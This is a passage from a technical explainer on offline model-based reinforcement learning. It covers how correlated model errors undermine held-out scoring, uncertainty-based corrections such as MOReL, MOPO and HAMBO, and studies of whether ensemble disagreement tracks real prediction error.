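Models fitted to the same log can share errors caused by chance events in it. A second dataset from the same behaviour policy would contain different chance events. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of such data on value functions. Training can exploit errors in value functions in a similar way to errors in dynamics models.

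Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained policies on recordings of HalfCheetah and saved them at various points. They tracked 1,000 recorded state-action pairs and estimated the true value of each with three rollouts in the real environment. The value function used in training overestimated these values. They then trained new value functions from scratch for the same policies, using separate data from the same behaviour policy, and these did not show the same overestimation.

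The new functions were still inaccurate, and their squared error generally grew as the policy moved away from the recorded behaviour, but their errors no longer favoured the policy. We want the same from a held-out model, because the held-out drop is right only if that model's mean return gap is close to zero.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain the result by treating the errors as a hidden extra reward for each state and action. If the errors stay similar between rounds of training, the policy can keep moving towards states where this false reward is higher. Using independent data in each round puts the false rewards on different states and actions.

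They illustrate this with a small grid in which one state always gives a reward of 1. Rewards in the many other states average −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. A single logged visit to one of these bad states has about a 7% chance of recording a reward above 1, so if 100 of them are visited once each, about seven will look better than the good state. About seven will also look better in a second log, but they will mostly be different ones. If a policy heads for the states that look better in one log, the rewards recorded for those states in the other log will therefore be −0.5 on average.

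An ensemble like ME-TRPO's cannot provide this check, because a lucky reward or transition in the shared data affects all of its members. If we have no second dataset, we can split the log by episode, train the policy in models fitted to one part, and score it in models fitted to the other, though each model then has less data.

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similar loss of accuracy from splitting the data. Some of their estimators combine a fitted model with reweighted episodes. These were generally somewhat less accurate when half the data went to the model and half to the reweighting than when all the data was used for both. However, they evaluated policies chosen in advance, so their comparison could not show the benefit that splitting has when the policy was trained on the same data.

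### Errors that all the models share

Splitting the log does not remove errors that come from the models' shared design or from information missing from the records, and these errors tend to make the models' scores too high or too low together. Suppose one model picks the policy it scores highest out of the ten, and that score averages 115.4 although the policy's real return is 100. If a second model's errors are the same size and have a correlation of 0.8 with the first model's, it scores that policy at 100 + 0.8 × 15.4, or about 112.3, on average. The held-out drop is then only 3.1, much smaller than the real return gap of 15.4.

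| Correlation between the models' errors | Winner's score in the second model | Held-out drop | Real return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 0.5 | 107.7 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| 0.8 | 112.3 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
| 0.95 | 114.6 | 0.8 | 15.4 |

Adding more models of the same kind does not solve the problem. If the errors of every pair of models have a correlation of 0.8, the average score in 100 held-out models is still about 112.3. Each model's error has a variance of 100, of which 80 is common to all the models and 20 is specific to that model. Averaging removes only the model-specific part. Return-level disagreement also measures only that part, so it is about √20, or 4.5, although each model's errors have a standard deviation of 10.

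The scores alone cannot show that the models' errors are correlated. If every model overestimates a policy's return by 12, that policy's row in the table looks the same as the row of a policy that really earns 12 more.

Thomas and Brunskill constructed an extreme case called ModelFail. Each episode has two steps. The first action leads to either an upper or a lower state. The second action has no effect, and the episode ends with a reward of 1 from the upper state or −1 from the lower one. The records do not distinguish the starting state from these two states, so a model fitted to the records has only one state before the end of the episode. The final reward therefore appears unrelated to the actions.

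The behaviour policy chose the upper state about 88% of the time. The fitted model therefore assigns every policy a value of 0.38, even with unlimited data, although the true values run from −0.5 to 0.5. (These figures appear to be averages per step, since an episode's total reward is 1 or −1.) The policy under evaluation chose the upper state about 12% of the time, so its true value is −0.38 and the model overestimates it by 0.76.

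Any number of models fitted this way would agree on a wrong estimate. If we fitted each one to its own set of 1,000 episodes, their estimates would have a standard deviation of only about 0.01. More data would reduce the disagreement further but leave the error unchanged. The held-out drop would also be close to zero.

A wrong assumption about the task can have the same effect. In a test on a small grid, Thomas and Brunskill gave the model an episode length of 101 steps when the real length was 100, which made its value predictions wrong near the end of an episode. Every model in an ensemble with that setting would share the error. Models that learned when to stop from the robot dataset Singh examined would also share an error, because the dataset's termination column is all zeros.

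A scoring method with different weaknesses has a better chance of exposing an error that the models share. In ModelFail, reweighting the recorded episodes gives estimates that approach the true value, because the weights depend on the recorded actions and not on the missing states. Reweighting gives −0.38 and the model gives 0.38, so comparing them would reveal the problem. But in another example, with 20 steps per episode and a model that quickly became accurate, the reweighting methods did much worse than the model. A disagreement there would mostly reflect noise in the reweighting.

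Comparing models with different designs can also help show that a return depends on one of them. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, report notable differences when a policy trained in the Vortex physics engine ran in Bullet, and vice versa. The engines may treat friction and contact differently, and changing the parameters of a single engine might not reproduce that difference. But two engines can share a simplification, and two neural networks with different architectures can learn from the same faulty records.

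Disagreement between models is stronger evidence than agreement. If two models' estimates of a policy's return differ by 40, the estimate depends on the choice of model, and at least one is wrong by 20 or more. Two models that agree can still both be wrong by any amount, so their agreement is reassuring only to the extent that we have reason to think their errors are independent.

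## How can disagreement be used to correct the estimate?

When the southern route scores 53 in one model and 28 in another, the score is doubtful, but the totals don't show which moves caused the difference. Most correction methods therefore measure how uncertain the models are about each prediction of the next state, given the current state and action, and lower the estimated return where the uncertainty is large. Researchers developed most of these methods for training policies, but the lowered return can also serve as a cautious score for a finished policy.

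### Measuring uncertainty about one step

Each model i in an ensemble of K models takes a state and an action and outputs μᵢ, its mean prediction of the next state. Many models also output σᵢ, the standard deviation they predict around that mean. Three common measures use these outputs, with ‖x‖ standing for the length of a vector x and μ̄ for the average of the means:

- Largest distance between two predictions: max ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ over all pairs of models
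- Largest predicted standard deviation: max ‖σᵢ‖ over all models
- Standard deviation of the means: √[(1/K) Σ(μᵢ − μ̄)²], calculated for each state dimension

Kidambi and colleagues use the largest distance in MOReL. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use the largest predicted standard deviation.

The largest distance and the standard deviation of the means compare the models with each other, so they capture a lack of knowledge. With enough data, all the models should predict the same mean, even if the environment is random. The predicted standard deviation, computed without comparing the models, is meant to capture the environment's randomness, which more data does not reduce.

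In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) also tested the "ensemble standard deviation", which combines the variance each model predicts, σᵢ², with the disagreement between the models' means. Its square is the average of the σᵢ² plus the variance of the means.

On a familiar floor in the hall, patches of wax make moves cover a full tile half the time and half a tile otherwise, and four models have all learned this. On an unfamiliar floor, two of the models predict a full tile and the other two predict half a tile, each with little predicted noise.

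| | Familiar, patchy floor | Unfamiliar floor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean predictions, in tiles | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Predicted standard deviation, each model | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Largest distance | 0 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the means | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.25 |

MOPO's measure is five times as large on the familiar floor as on the other one, although the models have learned the familiar floor well. The combined measure does not distinguish between the two floors.

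The distinction is less clear in practice. The simulated robots in D4RL move deterministically, so there is no randomness for σᵢ to capture. A network may still predict a large σᵢ where its errors are large, in which case σᵢ reflects a lack of knowledge. This may be why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as ensemble disagreement, although MOPO's main version does not compare the models' predictions.

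The largest distance between any two models' predictions also tends to grow with the number of models. If the predictions of a single number are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this distance averages about 2.1 among four models and 3.1 among ten. A cutoff chosen for four models would therefore be too strict for ten. Lu and colleagues found that measures based on a maximum shifted considerably as they added models, while the ensemble standard deviation changed much less.

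### Disagreement about steps and disagreement about returns

Models can make different predictions at every step and still give the same return. Suppose the robot's state includes the direction it faces, which has no effect on how it moves. One model predicts that every move turns the robot 10 degrees clockwise, and another predicts 10 degrees anticlockwise. Their predictions are 20 degrees apart for every state and action, but in both models the robot crosses in six moves and gets a return of 53.

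A small disagreement between models can also produce a large difference in return. Suppose two models agree exactly on five of a robot's six moves and differ by two centimetres on the other. In one model the robot just clears the edge of a stairwell, and the return is 53. In the other it falls in and the episode ends without a reward, so the return is 0.

The identity for the return gap explains both cases. A model error contributes to the gap only through G(s, a), the error's effect on the policy's real return. Nobody can calculate G without knowing the real returns, so correction methods use the uncertainty about the next state instead. As a result, they penalise the harmless disagreement about direction and may miss the harmful disagreement at the stairwell.

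### Ending the rollout where the models disagree

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. When a rollout reaches an unknown pair, it moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a penalty at every later step. Kidambi and colleagues call the result a pessimistic MDP.

No reward in the hall is below 0, so a HALT state that gives a reward of 0 forever is a sufficient penalty. The northern policy never reaches an unknown pair and keeps its score of 35. The southern policy enters HALT on its first move and scores 0, far below its real return of 23, but the two policies are now ranked correctly.

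In theory, a pair counts as known only if the model's distribution over next states is guaranteed to be within total variation distance α of the real one. The rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and HALT pays −R_max. Kidambi and colleagues' Theorem 1 then limits how far the score in the pessimistic MDP, M̂ₚ, can be from the real return:

J(π, M̂ₚ) ≤ J(π, M) + A + B

J(π, M̂ₚ) ≥ J(π, M) − A − B − C

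- A = 2R_max/(1−γ) × the total variation distance between the real and the learned start states
- B = 2γR_max/(1−γ)² × α
- C = 2R_max/(1−γ) × E[γᵀ], where T is the number of steps before the policy first meets an unknown pair in the real environment

A covers errors in where episodes start. B covers the model's errors on known pairs and has the same form as the simulation lemma.

C accounts for the return lost by halting. In an MDP that has the real dynamics on known pairs but sends unknown ones to HALT, the policy does as well as in the real environment until step T. After that it receives the lowest possible reward forever, for a discounted total of −R_max/(1−γ), when it might have earned up to R_max/(1−γ) in the real environment. Halting can therefore lower the return by as much as 2R_max/(1−γ), discounted by γᵀ, but can never raise it, so C appears only in the second inequality.

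The pessimistic score is only an approximate lower bound because it can exceed the real return by up to A + B. If γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, returns lie between −100 and 100. With α = 0.01, B is 198, so the score guarantees almost nothing even if the model's start states are right. With α = 0.0001, B is about 2. C depends on when the policy leaves familiar states. It is about 73 if that always happens after 100 steps, and 1.3 if it always happens after 500.

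### What the practical test does not guarantee

Nobody can check that guarantee from a log, so in practice MOReL treats a pair as known if the largest distance between any two of four networks' predictions is below a chosen threshold. If all four wrongly predict a full tile on the southern floor, their predictions agree, so the southern route counts as known and its score stays at 53.

The practical threshold also applies to the physical distance between predictions, whereas α limits total variation distance. If two models predict single points a millimetre apart, their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, even if the difference is harmless. A physical threshold above a millimetre would not flag it. No formula converts such a threshold into a value of α, so the theorem does not bound how far a practical MOReL score might exceed the real return.

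Kidambi and colleagues tested this by training policies in the pessimistic MDP on the type of data on which their unprotected policies had deteriorated. Throughout training, each policy's pessimistic return closely followed its real return and never substantially exceeded it.

This is good evidence that the practical test can work, but the datasets were large and the policies began as imitations of the recorded behaviour. A smaller dataset, or a policy that did not begin as an imitation, would be a harder case.

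### Subtracting a penalty from each reward

MOPO lets the rollout continue and lowers each reward in proportion to the uncertainty u at that step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

The justification combines the identity for the return gap with the bound on G(s, a) used in the simulation lemma, which is R_max/(1−γ) times the total variation distance between the model and the real dynamics. If u is at least as large as that distance everywhere and λ = γR_max/(1−γ), the penalties add up to at least the return gap, so the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return.

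This λ makes the penalty large. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, λ is 99, so misplacing 1% of the probability reduces the reward by 0.99 per step, almost the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues instead tune λ. They also acknowledge that their practical measure of u has no theoretical guarantee, so the penalised return is no longer certain to be a lower bound.

The hall example shows how much the corrected estimate depends on λ. Suppose we score the southern route in model A and set u for every southern move to 0.25 tiles, the standard deviation of the means of models A and B.

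| λ | Southern score | Northern score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 35 |
| 10 | 43 | 35 |
| 20 | 32 | 35 |
| 30 | 22 | 35 |

The policies are ranked correctly once λ exceeds about 17, but the southern score falls below the real return of 23 only once λ reaches about 29. A penalty can therefore be large enough for choosing a policy but still too small for a safe estimate of its return.

A penalty is also less severe than HALT. If only the first of the six moves were unfamiliar, MOReL would still score the route 0, while MOPO with λ = 20 would subtract only 4.5. Yu and colleagues describe this as an advantage in principle, because a policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

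### How much the choice of penalty mattered

Yu and colleagues compared several penalties on four tasks. Two used standard D4RL data. In the other two, the logged robots ran forward, but the new reward was for jumping or for running at an angle. The table gives average real returns.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, mixed data | Walker, mixed data | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
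| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| The model's true error | 6,984 | not available | 3,819 | not available |

The penalty made almost no difference to the average on HalfCheetah's mixed data, but training on the two new tasks mostly failed without one. The choice of uncertainty measure mattered less. On the jumping task, penalising the model's true error worked no better than penalising its predicted standard deviation. This may be because the size of an error in the next state is not the same as its effect on the return.

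A penalty did not always help. On hopper data from a mixture of medium and expert policies, MOPO had a normalised score of 24, compared with 56 for the same kind of training without a penalty and 112 for imitating the data. Later results from Lu and colleagues suggest that the problem was not too strong a penalty. They kept MOPO's uncertainty measure but raised the score to 106 with a penalty weight λ of about 39 and rollouts of 43 steps. The original experiments had tried only 1 and 5 for each setting.

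In one set of experiments, long rollouts with large penalties often worked well. Model errors tended to come in spikes rather than simply build up along a rollout, and after a spike the rollout could return to states that the model predicted well. This favours penalising the bad steps over ending the rollout.

With one setting for all 12 datasets (20-step rollouts, the ensemble standard deviation, and a rule that adjusted λ automatically), the average score was 49, compared with 34 for MOPO in the same code. An automated search for the best settings on each dataset raised the average to 65. The best λ ranged from about 0.2 to 39, the rollout length from 5 to 47, and the number of models from 6 to 13. Such a search normally requires real returns, which a log alone doesn't provide.

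All these numbers measure the quality of the trained policies, not the accuracy of their penalised returns. Penalties may also help training by keeping policies away from states with wrong value estimates, as Sims and colleagues argued, but that would not make the penalised return a better estimate.

Versions of MOPO remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a MOPO-style penalty based on the model's epistemic uncertainty to train policies for real robots.

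### Scoring under the worst plausible dynamics

A penalty lowers the score without showing what might go wrong. HAMBO, introduced in *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation* (Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues, 2023), instead searches for the dynamics that would be worst for the policy while still being plausible given the data. It is meant for scoring a fixed policy, not training one.

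For each state and action, HAMBO builds a range of plausible next states, μ̄ ± βσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the means and β sets the width. A second policy, the adversary, chooses a next state from this range at every step to make the return as low as possible. HAMBO scores the evaluated policy by its return under the most damaging adversary.

On the southern floor, μ̄ is 0.75 tiles and σ is 0.25. With β = 1, the adversary can slow the robot to half a tile per move, which gives a score of 28. This is still above the real return of 23, because the real robot covers only about 0.43 tiles per move, which is below the adversary's minimum. With β = 2, the adversary can slow the robot to a quarter of a tile per move. The crossing then takes 24 moves and the score is 8, which is a valid but loose lower bound.

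Rothfuss and colleagues prove that if the ranges contain the real dynamics for every state and action with a chosen probability, the score is a lower bound on the real return with that same probability. They also bound how far the score can fall below the real return. That distance is smaller if the policy mostly visits states where σ is small, but the bound grows exponentially with episode length. For certain smooth dynamics, they prove that the score approaches the real return as data accumulate, provided the log covers everything the policy does.

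Neural networks do not provide such ranges, so Rothfuss and colleagues withhold part of the log and rescale the networks' uncertainty until it matches the errors on that part. They note that this does not guarantee correct ranges elsewhere, but report that it reliably gave lower bounds in their control experiments.

A simpler version runs the policy in each model for whole episodes and uses the lowest average return as the estimate. For policies P, Q and R in the earlier table, this gives 78, 55 and 50. With more than about 20 models, a low quantile is recommended instead of the minimum. The result depends on which models are in the ensemble, and it is too high if they all share an error that inflates the return.

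The same idea can be used in training. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes) trains the policy against a model trained to make the policy's value low.

### Reweighting the models

Another option is to average over the models and give some of them more weight. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) does this during policy training. Its method, PSPO, draws models at random with probabilities proportional to exp(−βF), where β sets how strongly the weights favour models with a low F. A model's F is the average, over a batch of states and actions, of

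[Q(s, a) − (r + γ × the average value of the next state in that model)]²

A model gains weight when its predictions are consistent with Q, the current estimate of the policy's value, not when they match recorded transitions more closely. This could reinforce an error in Q. For example, if Q already has the high values that a fast southern floor implies, model A gains weight over model B because it is consistent with Q.

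Which policy looks best can depend on the weights. If we average whole-episode returns, the southern route beats the northern one whenever model A has more than about 27% of the weight.

PSPO limits exploitation without penalizing uncertainty. It keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data and limits how much each update can change it. Its average score on 18 D4RL datasets was 91, against 88 for the strongest pessimistic method in the comparison and 65 for MOReL. When all models had equal weight, PSPO's score fell on every dataset, by 2% to 68%.

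These results show that a policy can do well without pessimistic training, but they do not make its estimated return safer to rely on. PSPO's models consistently predicted higher returns than the real ones, even as the real returns improved. The weights were also very uneven on some tasks. For HalfCheetah, they were equivalent to using only 1.3 to 2 of the ten models, so a return averaged with those weights could depend almost entirely on one model.

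### Using a single model

In *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) question whether an ensemble is needed. They used MOPO with a single autoregressive model, which predicts the dimensions of the next state in sequence, and based the penalty on the model's predicted standard deviation. They report better performance on D4RL than with ensembles.

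Their argument relies on the model being calibrated, which means, for example, that 90% of real next states fall within its 90% ranges. D4RL's robots are deterministic, so any spread in a calibrated model's predictions must come from the model's own errors. That spread can therefore be used in place of disagreement between models.

This reasoning fails in a random environment, because a penalty based on a single predicted standard deviation would be large on the patchy floor even if the model had learned the floor's dynamics accurately. A model calibrated on logged transitions may also still be miscalibrated in unfamiliar states. Finally, one model is not enough to calculate the policy's domain dependence, which requires a second return for comparison.

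### The cost of pessimism

Pessimistic methods treat unfamiliar states as bad, so they can reject a good route. Suppose the real southern floor were as fast as in model A. The southern route would earn 53, but MOReL would score it 0, the MOPO penalty with λ = 20 would score it 32, and HAMBO with β = 1 would score it 28. All three would choose the northern route, which earns 18 less. The log is the same whether the floor is fast or waxed, so no method can tell from it which route is better.

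Yu and colleagues' theory limits this loss. If u is a valid bound on the model's error, the policy that training finds has a real return at least as high as any other policy's real return minus twice that other policy's expected total penalty. The penalty counts twice because the model may already underestimate the other policy's return by that amount, and the penalty then lowers the estimate again. If a good policy stays in familiar states, its penalty is small, so the trained policy's real return can't be much lower. The guarantee is weak for a good policy that visits unfamiliar states.

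Kidambi and colleagues prove that some of this loss is unavoidable. They construct a task in which the best policy needs transitions that the log lacks, so any method that learns from the log alone must fall short of that policy. In their experiments, MOReL's walker policy had a return of 3,709 when it learned from a partly trained policy's data, but only 1,290 when it learned from the same amount of data from a random policy. Pessimism probably explains only part of this gap, since a model fitted to random behaviour may also predict good walking poorly.

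A policy trained with a moderate penalty can still outperform the logged data. On the jumping task, MOPO's average return was 4,017, while the best recorded episode would have earned 1,809. From data of an ant running straight ahead, MOPO could learn to make it run at 45 degrees, but not at 60 or 90 degrees.

How much underestimation is acceptable depends on the decision. If a policy needs a return of at least 20 to be used, a valid lower bound of 25 is enough, even if the real return is 50. Ranking policies by their lower bounds is riskier, because the policy closest to the recorded behaviour may rank first only because the models' training data covers it best.

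## Does disagreement follow the models' real error?

Penalties, cutoffs and worst-case scores all assume that models disagree most where they are most wrong. Even when an ensemble's spread ranks the errors correctly, it can understate their size. For example, if a model's errors on three moves are 1, 2 and 4 centimetres and the spread is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 centimetres, the spread is ten times too small. If someone then waxes the floor and the errors double, the spread may not change.

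How much each failure matters depends on the method. MOReL has to separate bad predictions from good ones, so it needs a spread that ranks them in the right order and a suitable threshold. MOPO multiplies the uncertainty by λ, which can correct a spread that is ten times too small everywhere, but not one that is five times too small on some moves and fifty times too small on others. HAMBO builds its ranges of next states from the spread, so the spread has to be the right size. None of the three can protect against a change in the environment that doesn't affect the spread.

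### Ranking the errors

Lu and colleagues tested the ranking on states that policies reach when they exploit a model. They trained policies without a penalty and took the five whose returns the models overestimated most. For each step of these policies' simulated rollouts, they put the real environment in the same state, took the same action and measured the error in the model's prediction. For comparison, they tested the models on D4RL recordings of other policies. The table compares these errors with the ensemble standard deviation.

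| | Recordings of other policies | Policies that exploit the model |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, rank correlation | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| HalfCheetah, Pearson correlation | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Hopper, rank correlation | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Hopper, Pearson correlation | 0.56 | 0.55 |

On HalfCheetah, the ranking was worse for the policies that most need correcting. On the hopper it was equally good for both.

They also checked how well disagreement identifies the largest 1% of errors. A randomly chosen large error came with more disagreement than a randomly chosen ordinary step 93% of the time. But ordinary steps are 99 times as common, so most steps flagged for high disagreement can still be ordinary ones. The average precision, roughly the share of flagged steps that have large errors, was only 0.25. A cutoff strict enough to catch most large errors would also end many accurate rollouts.

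Singh found a much higher rank correlation, 0.90, for the released model of the four-legged robot. This figure pools every step up to the 100th from 20 trajectories. Error and disagreement can both grow during a rollout, so part of such a correlation may come from time alone. However, from the eighth step on, disagreement ranked the errors better than the step number did. On shorter segments, it also clearly ranked them better than the size of the predicted movement, which needs only one model. For whole trajectories, whether it did better depended on the type of correlation.

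Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, removed the effect of time by comparing only predictions for the same step. Their simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table. The world model, DINO-WM, passes each camera image through a fixed, pretrained network and predicts that network's output for the next image. These outputs have no physical units, so Khan and Šiljak trained another network to read the block's position from them. They compared the disagreement among three models with the error in the block's predicted position.

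One step ahead, the rank correlation between disagreement and real error was 0.56 over 9,400 predictions. Disagreement also rises when the block moves more, but the correlation was still 0.41 with the amount of movement held constant. In simulated rollouts, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15 and to between 0.1 and 0.2 by step 50. With all steps pooled, the step number alone ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

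How well disagreement ranks the errors can also depend on the actions. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five models of a simulated running robot that also predict the output of a fixed image network. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error when the data came from a policy for the task, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. The errors were measured in the network's output, not in physical units.

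Vakalis then combined disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking for these five models, but the same formula made it slightly worse for two other kinds of model, where the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.76 and from 0.42 to 0.39. Adding distance therefore doesn't always improve the ranking, so it needs to be tested again on each kind of model.

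### Whether the spread is large enough

Coverage is the share of real errors that fall within a predicted range. If errors are normally distributed and the predicted standard deviation is right, 68% of them fall within one standard deviation and 95% within two.

On the four-legged robot, Singh found that only 16% of one-step errors were within one standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions. At 100 steps, the share was 4.6%. For 68% of errors to be within one standard deviation, the ensemble's spread would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step, 31 times at 100 steps and 42 times at 368 steps.

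No single λ can correct a shortfall that grows like this. If we choose λ so that the scaled spread matches the error at one step, it will be only about a fifth of the error at 100 steps. However, MOPO's penalty is meant to reflect the error of each separate step, whereas the error at 100 steps has accumulated since the rollout began. The shortfall at one step is therefore the fairer criticism of the penalty. The later figures show that the spread is a poor guide to how far the simulated robot has drifted from the real one.

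Much of the growth comes from feeding every member the ensemble's average prediction, which stops their disagreement from building up. Suppose models A and B predict a southern crossing this way, with A predicting a full tile per move and B half a tile. After six moves, their average position is 4.5 tiles from the west door. Their predictions for the last move differ by only half a tile, a standard deviation of 0.25 tiles. The real robot has covered about 2.6 tiles, so the error is about 1.9 tiles, almost eight times the standard deviation.

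If each model follows its own predictions, model A puts the robot at six tiles and model B at three. The average is still 4.5 and the error still 1.9, but the standard deviation is now 1.5. When Singh made the same change to the robot's ensemble, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Scoring a policy in one model per episode has the same benefit.

One cause of the remaining shortfall is that all five members use the same recurrent network to summarise recent states and actions, and differ only in small output layers. Each member therefore shares 89% of its parameters with the others. If the shared network discards a sign that a foot is slipping, no output layer can recover it, and the members won't disagree about the slip.

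Singh trained ensembles with and without shared layers and tested them on episodes withheld from training. When each member followed its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps was 42% with shared layers and 48% with fully separate networks. The separate networks also had more parameters, which may explain some of this gain. Their coverage was still far below 68%, as we would expect if models fitted to the same data make correlated errors.

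These results again come from a single robot. Singh trained no policy, so we don't know how much the poor calibration would harm one. The 4.6% applies to the released forecasting code. The code for training policies instead uses one member for each simulated robot, and Singh did not test it.

### Simulations that drift to familiar states

Disagreement can even fall while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of dynamics model used by Dreamer, a well-known method for learning from camera images. The model compresses the images into an internal state and then simulates how that state changes, without generating new images. The researchers trained it five times on each of four simulated control tasks, with five additional networks, and measured uncertainty by how much those networks disagreed about the next internal state.

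For each trained model, they chose the ten start states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most. They simulated 50 steps from each, repeated the same actions in the real environment, and compared the positions of the robot's body.

The error grew in both groups. Disagreement stayed low in rollouts from the familiar states. In rollouts from the unfamiliar states, it started high but quickly fell to the same low level. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's tendency to move towards states that were common in training. For example, if a running robot trips, the model might predict that it returns to its usual stride within a few steps. The five networks would then agree about the next stride even though the real robot had fallen.

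The model also consistently predicted rewards that were too high, unless new camera images kept correcting its internal state. This is probably because many of the familiar states came from successful behaviour, so drifting towards them raises the predicted reward. A penalty based on disagreement would lower the score during the first few steps of such a rollout but have little effect later, when the errors are larger.

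The evidence for the drift is weaker than the evidence for the growing error. The drift appears in plots that reduce the internal state to two dimensions, an analysis that Berger and colleagues call qualitative. They also chose the unfamiliar start states because disagreement was high there, so it would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. But that would not explain why the physical error grew as disagreement fell.

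By contrast, when an ensemble predicted a robot's physical state directly, its rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable and disagreement was high. Khan and Šiljak did not find the drift in their image-based models either; disagreement rose steadily over 50 steps, although it ranked the errors poorly. The problem therefore seems to depend on the type of model, and results for MOPO or MOReL on physical states may not carry over to models that learn from images.

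### When the environment changes

The environment may also change after the log is recorded. Khan and Šiljak ran 200 pairs of episodes. Both episodes in a pair had the same start state and actions, but the researchers changed the environment partway through one of them. At every step, the models received the last three real images and predicted the next one. The table shows how much each quantity changed relative to the unchanged episode.

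| Change | Error in the block's position | Mismatch with the next real image | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| More friction between robot and block | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove to the block | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

The shove is an unfair test at first because the models had not yet received an image of the displaced block. Two steps later they had received one, and disagreement was 0.74 times its usual level. A lighting change that did not affect the block's motion raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did. An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged episodes went off in only 2% of episodes with a slippery floor.

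To find out why, they replaced the two earlier images with copies of the latest one, which removed all evidence of how the block had been moving. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier images with ones from another episode raised the error by 6% to 65%, so the predictions depend on those images but depend little on the block's motion between them.

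Training did little to make the models use that motion. Friction never varied in the training data, and the block moved only while the robot was pushing it, so the latest image and the action were almost enough to predict what came next. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble would not help, because its members can't disagree about evidence that none of them uses. Training with different amounts of friction might help with slippery floors, but some other property would still be constant in the data.

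The study covers one task, and its three models were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the released DINO-WM model. The released model also ignored the block's motion, so undertraining probably doesn't explain that part of the result.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, saw a similar failure with a different kind of model. They trained it on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car went 1.5 times as fast. An existing safety method based on disagreement did not raise an alarm before the car hit an obstacle, and disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it. On a simulated robot arm, the same method classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

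When we score a policy from a fixed log, even a model that interprets motion correctly can't detect such a change, because the simulated rollouts contain no new observations. The models give the same scores and the same disagreement whether or not someone has waxed the real floor since the log was recorded.

### Uncertainty is not the same as danger

A model can predict a crash with low uncertainty. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tests whether penalising uncertainty makes a simulated robot safer. The robot crosses a ten-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it detects with a laser scanner. At each step, a planner simulates 50 sequences of ten actions and picks the one with the lowest sum of final distance to the goal and a penalty for risk. The table shows the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

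| Risk penalty | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time until a collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Uncertainty correlated only weakly (0.11) with closeness to an obstacle. Near moving obstacles, the correlation was slightly negative, because the model could predict their motion well once the robot had detected them. Penalising uncertainty could therefore push the robot out of open areas and into narrow but predictable gaps.

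The increase from 26% to 34% is less certain than the failure to reduce collisions. With 200 episodes, each percentage has a margin of error of about 6 points, and Wang reports no significance test for the increase. The difference between uncertainty and the learned collision predictor is much clearer.

The planner's basic objective also counted only distance to the goal and a small penalty for large actions. The uncertainty penalty therefore had to replace a missing collision penalty, which is not its role in MOPO. If the reward includes a large penalty for collisions, a model that confidently predicts one will give the plan a low return even without a penalty for disagreement. The experiment shows that model uncertainty is a poor measure of danger, but not that it fails to protect a policy from errors in the model. Wang also limits the conclusion to tasks with hidden information and sudden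 losses.

### Rescaling the spread

If the spread has the wrong size, the simplest correction is to multiply it by a constant. On the four-legged robot, the required constant grew with the length of the forecast, so Singh fitted a separate one for each length, using nine episodes for fitting and the tenth for testing. After this correction, the released model's coverage within one standard deviation was within ten percentage points of 68% at every length tested.

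Large errors were still too common. At 100 steps, only 84% of errors were within two standard deviations, compared with the 95% expected from a normal distribution. A multiplier widens the range but can't change the shape of the distribution, which here has more extreme errors than a normal one.

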